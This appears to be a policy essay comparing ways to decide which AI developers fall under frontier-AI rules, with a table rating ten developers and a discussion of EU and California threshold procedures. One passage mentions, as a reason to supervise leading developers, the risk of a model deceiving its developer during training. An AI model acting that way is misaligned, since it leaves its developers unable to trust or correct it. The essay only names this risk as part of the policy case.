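Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that the number of users matters because a model's political or cultural bias can have a large effect on society if it slightly affects each of millions of people, even if the model is nowhere near the frontier. They don't think wide use alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe. The number of users is therefore a poor way to find a follower with a dangerous skill. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can count the people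 who use downloaded copies.

Designation is the most precise of these tools because it subjects only the designated developers to the rules. But officials need time to gather evidence and defend their decision, and the developer may have published the weights by then.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to base the rules on the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say this is only an illustration, and that lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

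They compare AI developers to banks. A drug that has left the factory doesn't normally become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one by one. But a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail, so American regulators supervise many banks as institutions. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking, because a widely used model faces new attacks all the time and its safety depends on how the developer responds.

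This approach covers risks that rules for models can miss. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, fail to spot a saboteur on its staff, or use its models internally to trade on financial markets. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below any compute threshold. It might also have one model that is good at acting autonomously and a weaker one that knows about biological weapons, which become dangerous when combined.

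Company rules also make the definition of a new model less important. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found in its systems, and separately before any decision likely to increase capability a lot. This would work well if the same few firms produced more models, since the number of companies reporting wouldn't change.

A company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan say courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. They also expect so few companies to be near the threshold that such a split would be easy to spot.

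They find another objection more worrying. If dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders will miss those developers. They concede this and admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else.

This could matter soon, because Z.ai was probably under the sample threshold in the year before it released GLM-5.3. In 2025, Z.ai and MiniMax together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic. If Anthropic's spending grew fourfold a year from 2023, it reached about $7 billion in 2025, which puts the two Chinese companies together below $700 million.

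Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. That is probably true of the companies at the top, but a fixed spending threshold can also go out of date. A developer that starts at $100 million a year and triples its spending annually will pass $1 billion in just over two years.

A revenue threshold like California's is easier to check, since companies already keep audited accounts, but it can miss a well-funded start-up with few customers.

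### Ten developers under five tests

The table applies five of these tests to the ten developers that had reached GPT-5's level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by September 2026. In the compute columns, "yes" means a public estimate puts at least one of the developer's models above the threshold, and "unknown" means public estimates don't establish whether any of its models is above it. The spending column uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

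| Developer | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | At least a tenth of the largest known run | Within 10 ECI points of the best model | Over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | perhaps | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | unknown | yes | yes | yes |
| Moonshot AI | unknown | unknown | unknown | yes | unknown |
| Google | yes | unknown | borderline | yes | very probably |
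| Alibaba | yes, narrowly | unknown | unknown | yes | unknown |
| xAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | very probably |
| DeepSeek | unknown | unknown | unknown | yes | unknown |
| Meta | yes | unknown | borderline | yes | very probably |
| Z.ai | yes, in 2024 | unknown | unknown | no | probably not in 2025 |
| Thinking Machines | unknown | unknown | unknown | no | unknown |
| **Definite yes** | **7** | **1** | **3** | **8** | **2** |

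"Very probably" is an inference from the size of the three companies' data centres. Google is borderline because the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra is exactly a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. Meta is borderline because its only qualifying model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI listed it.

Only the capability column has no unknowns. Outsiders can test a model themselves, but they depend on the company to disclose its compute and accounts. A regulator with the power to demand records could fill in many of the unknowns in the other columns, at least for companies it has authority over.

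Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are the clearest reason not to rely on compute alone. Both were within 10 points of the best model, but public estimates don't show either of them above any of the compute thresholds. Z.ai, by contrast, passed 10^25 FLOP in 2024 but missed the capability cutoff by about half a point. It had released GLM-5.3 weeks earlier, though the September scores may not include that model. A test of general capability could therefore have exempted the developer that a regulator worried about hacking would most want to supervise.

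The table leaves out the six other developers known to have passed 10^25 FLOP, such as Inflection.

Expert estimates of which companies are covered don't match the public compute data either. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Of these five, only Anthropic has a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and xAI, the clearest case, isn't named as an example. Brookings may well be right about all five, but outsiders can't confirm it.

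### Scaling the duties and preparing for the spread

No single test works for every developer in the table, so a regulator might combine several and attach different duties to each. The EU and California already have tiers. The Commission mentioned in its spring 2025 answers that it could add thresholds as well as change the existing one.

Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend saving the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This could save a lot of work. Suppose 43 new models pass 10^25 FLOP in a year, a quick check takes two person-weeks per model, and 12 models need a full evaluation of one person-year each. Checking all 43 and fully evaluating the 12 would take under 14 person-years, compared with 43 person-years for fully evaluating every model.

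The quick check has to test for the dangerous skills, or it could miss a model like GLM-5.3. It also has to be hard to fail on purpose, because a developer would save money by making its model look weak. More tiers also mean more boundaries to argue over. But most mistakes would be easy to correct if every developer above the lowest threshold had to tell the regulator that its model exists.

None of this helps once a dangerous capability is widely available. A regulator could then lower the threshold to cover everyone with the capability, but Erben and colleagues advise doing this only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models. Ball and Ramakrishnan think strict rules on who may use or possess powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between governments.

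A higher count or a shorter lag supports massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure, including wide use of frontier models for defence. This is the only option that works against every developer, known or unknown, at home or abroad, and it doesn't depend on an accurate count. Erben and colleagues note that successful preparation could later justify a *higher* threshold, because a dangerous model may stop being dangerous once society has built defences against it.

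Much of the cost of preparation falls on the organisations that have to make the changes, such as hospitals, utilities and software maintainers, many of which have little money to spare. Preparation also works better for some dangers than others. A software company can fix a flaw within days, while a new vaccine takes far longer. For biological weapons, preparation is therefore a weaker substitute for keeping the capability from spreading, although it may still be the best option left if the capability has already spread.

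### Who can change the thresholds

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it. The European Parliament and the member states can object, but no new law is needed. Under *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and may need to consider algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this as a statutory duty, but the duty has no deadline and the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

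The article also leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise the threshold if the aim is to single out the most advanced models. If the aim is instead to cover a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Since the Act defines systemic risk by the most advanced models, raising the threshold fits its text better.

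The Commission can also use the same power to add benchmarks and indicators, so it could probably introduce a capability test without a new law. It is less clear whether it could replace the fixed number with a formula based on the largest training run.

Officials have discussed changing the threshold since at least 2025. MLex reported that summer that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states about an update on 18 September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and gave systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. By April, Bertuzzi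 reported, the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to change the threshold by early December 2026. The version of the law consolidated on 27 July still sets it at 10^25, and there is no sign of a later amendment. The Commission also doesn't appear to have published a decision designating a model below the threshold. It may have begun either process privately.

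The Commission can also shorten the list without changing the threshold, by accepting providers' arguments that their models pose no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), and the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer with an outdated model just above 10^25 FLOP could therefore argue its way off the list. If dozens did so, the Commission would in effect be raising the threshold one model at a time, which takes much more work than raising it once.

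California's procedure is weaker because its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. Each year, the department must advise the legislature on whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The first recommendations aren't due until 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

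The Center for Data Innovation worries that the legal definitions will diverge as governments update them. It wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, write a dynamic definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks. That would reduce duplication for developers, but any mistake in the definition would affect every law that used it.

Revising a threshold more often keeps it more accurate but makes the rules less predictable. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year, backed by continuous monitoring. If compute grows four- to fivefold a year, even regulators who review every six months have to set a threshold that will still make sense after the compute used in the largest training runs has roughly doubled. The Commission has never changed the Act's threshold.

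### Whether rules for a few companies are futile

The case against targeted rules is that followers catch up within months and some of them publish their weights, so anyone who wants a dangerous capability can wait and download it. The evaluations that careful companies pay for don't prevent this. The rules might even make things worse, because a company that follows them loses a quarter of a four-month commercial lead to a 30-day review.

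For capabilities that people can already download, this argument is correct.

Supporters of targeted rules reply that the next danger will probably also appear first at the frontier. If officials learn about it there, they have time to act before the first follower catches up. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks, such as a model deceiving its developer during training, are specific to the most advanced systems. Those risks would justify supervising the leading developers even if everything less advanced were freely available.

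How much time a rule gives defenders depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a leader finishes training a model on day 0, and an independent follower publishes the weights of an equally capable model on day 180. With no rule, the leader releases its model to everyone on day 0. Defenders have 180 days before attackers get a version without safeguards, but no head start on attackers who can get past the leader's safeguards. Now suppose a rule gives defenders access on day 0 and the public access on day 60. Defenders gain a 60-day head start on everyone else, and the follower still publishes its weights on day 180.

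If the follower instead depends on the leader's outputs and needs 180 days after the public release, the rule also delays the follower's release, to day 240. So a rule of this kind delays followers more when they depend on distillation.

Much of the benefit in this example comes from the lag itself, and the rule mainly makes sure that defenders can use it. In 2026 defenders could use it because Anthropic chose to give selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. Another company might have released the model to everyone on the first day.

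The best objection to this reply is that defenders may not use the time. Suppose officials spend one month reviewing a model, partners take two months to find flaws in their software, and users take another two months to install the fixes. A nine-month lag would cover those five months with four left over, but with a four-month lag, the last fixes would arrive after attackers have the capability.

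The answer to a shorter lag is therefore to start earlier or do more at once. Partners could begin testing while officials are still reviewing the model. Erben and colleagues propose three reports from each developer: one when it commits the compute (typically three to four weeks before training begins), one when training ends, and one when the model is final. Training usually takes two to six months, so the first report would give officials time to assemble a team, although they couldn't learn from it what the model will be able to do.

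The assumption that new dangers appear at the frontier could also fail. It has held for general capability since 2023, and the big jump in hacking capability in April 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a specialised biology model could be dangerous with far less compute and a low score on general tests. Epoch AI's mid-2025 search found no biology model above 10^25 FLOP, so the EU's compute threshold would probably miss a dangerous one.

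Targeted rules are still worth having as an early-warning system, as long as somebody acts on the warning. They would lose most of their value if the lag fell to a few weeks, because hardly anyone could install a fix in that time. The same would happen if the leaders had to report new capabilities but nobody had the job of telling hospitals and software companies what to fix.

### Followers abroad and small entrants

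The AI Act doesn't cover models available only outside the EU, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the rules could make developers less willing to release a model there. If several developers withheld their models, the EU's list could shrink while the number of frontier models worldwide grew. The Commission shouldn't take a shorter list as evidence that there are fewer developers.

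The Commission can fine a provider and restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Both penalties matter to a company with European customers, but much less to one that publishes its weights and has no European business.

Checking a foreign developer's compute is difficult too. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of compute, as banks must identify their customers to prevent money laundering. But they report that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad. Even then, a developer could split a training run among several cloud companies or use its own chips.

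Regulators have some influence over closed models from abroad because they control access to their market. They can also test each open-weight release quickly, as the UK and US institutes did with Kimi K3, and warn defenders, even if the developer doesn't need their market and they have no authority over it.

Small domestic developers have the opposite problem, because the rules can easily reach them. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that a compute threshold exempts them as long as the models it covers cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. That protection is already weakening, since 10^25 FLOP on rented H100 chips costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

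The maximum fine for these companies under the AI Act is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of a year's sales. The Commission doesn't have to impose the maximum, but an investor may still worry about it.

Exempting every small company would be simple and would protect competition, but it would also exempt any that trains a model with a dangerous skill, which becomes more likely as the cost of catching up falls. A better compromise is to keep the duty to report but make it cheaper to meet. A government institute could run the hacking and biology tests so that a start-up wouldn't have to hire specialists, and the full duties would apply only if the results were worrying.

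Small developers also need to know early whether a rule will apply to them, because they can't easily redesign a training run halfway through. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish a non-binding range in which they expect to set future thresholds. A company planning a six-month run could then see whether its model was likely to be covered when it was finished.
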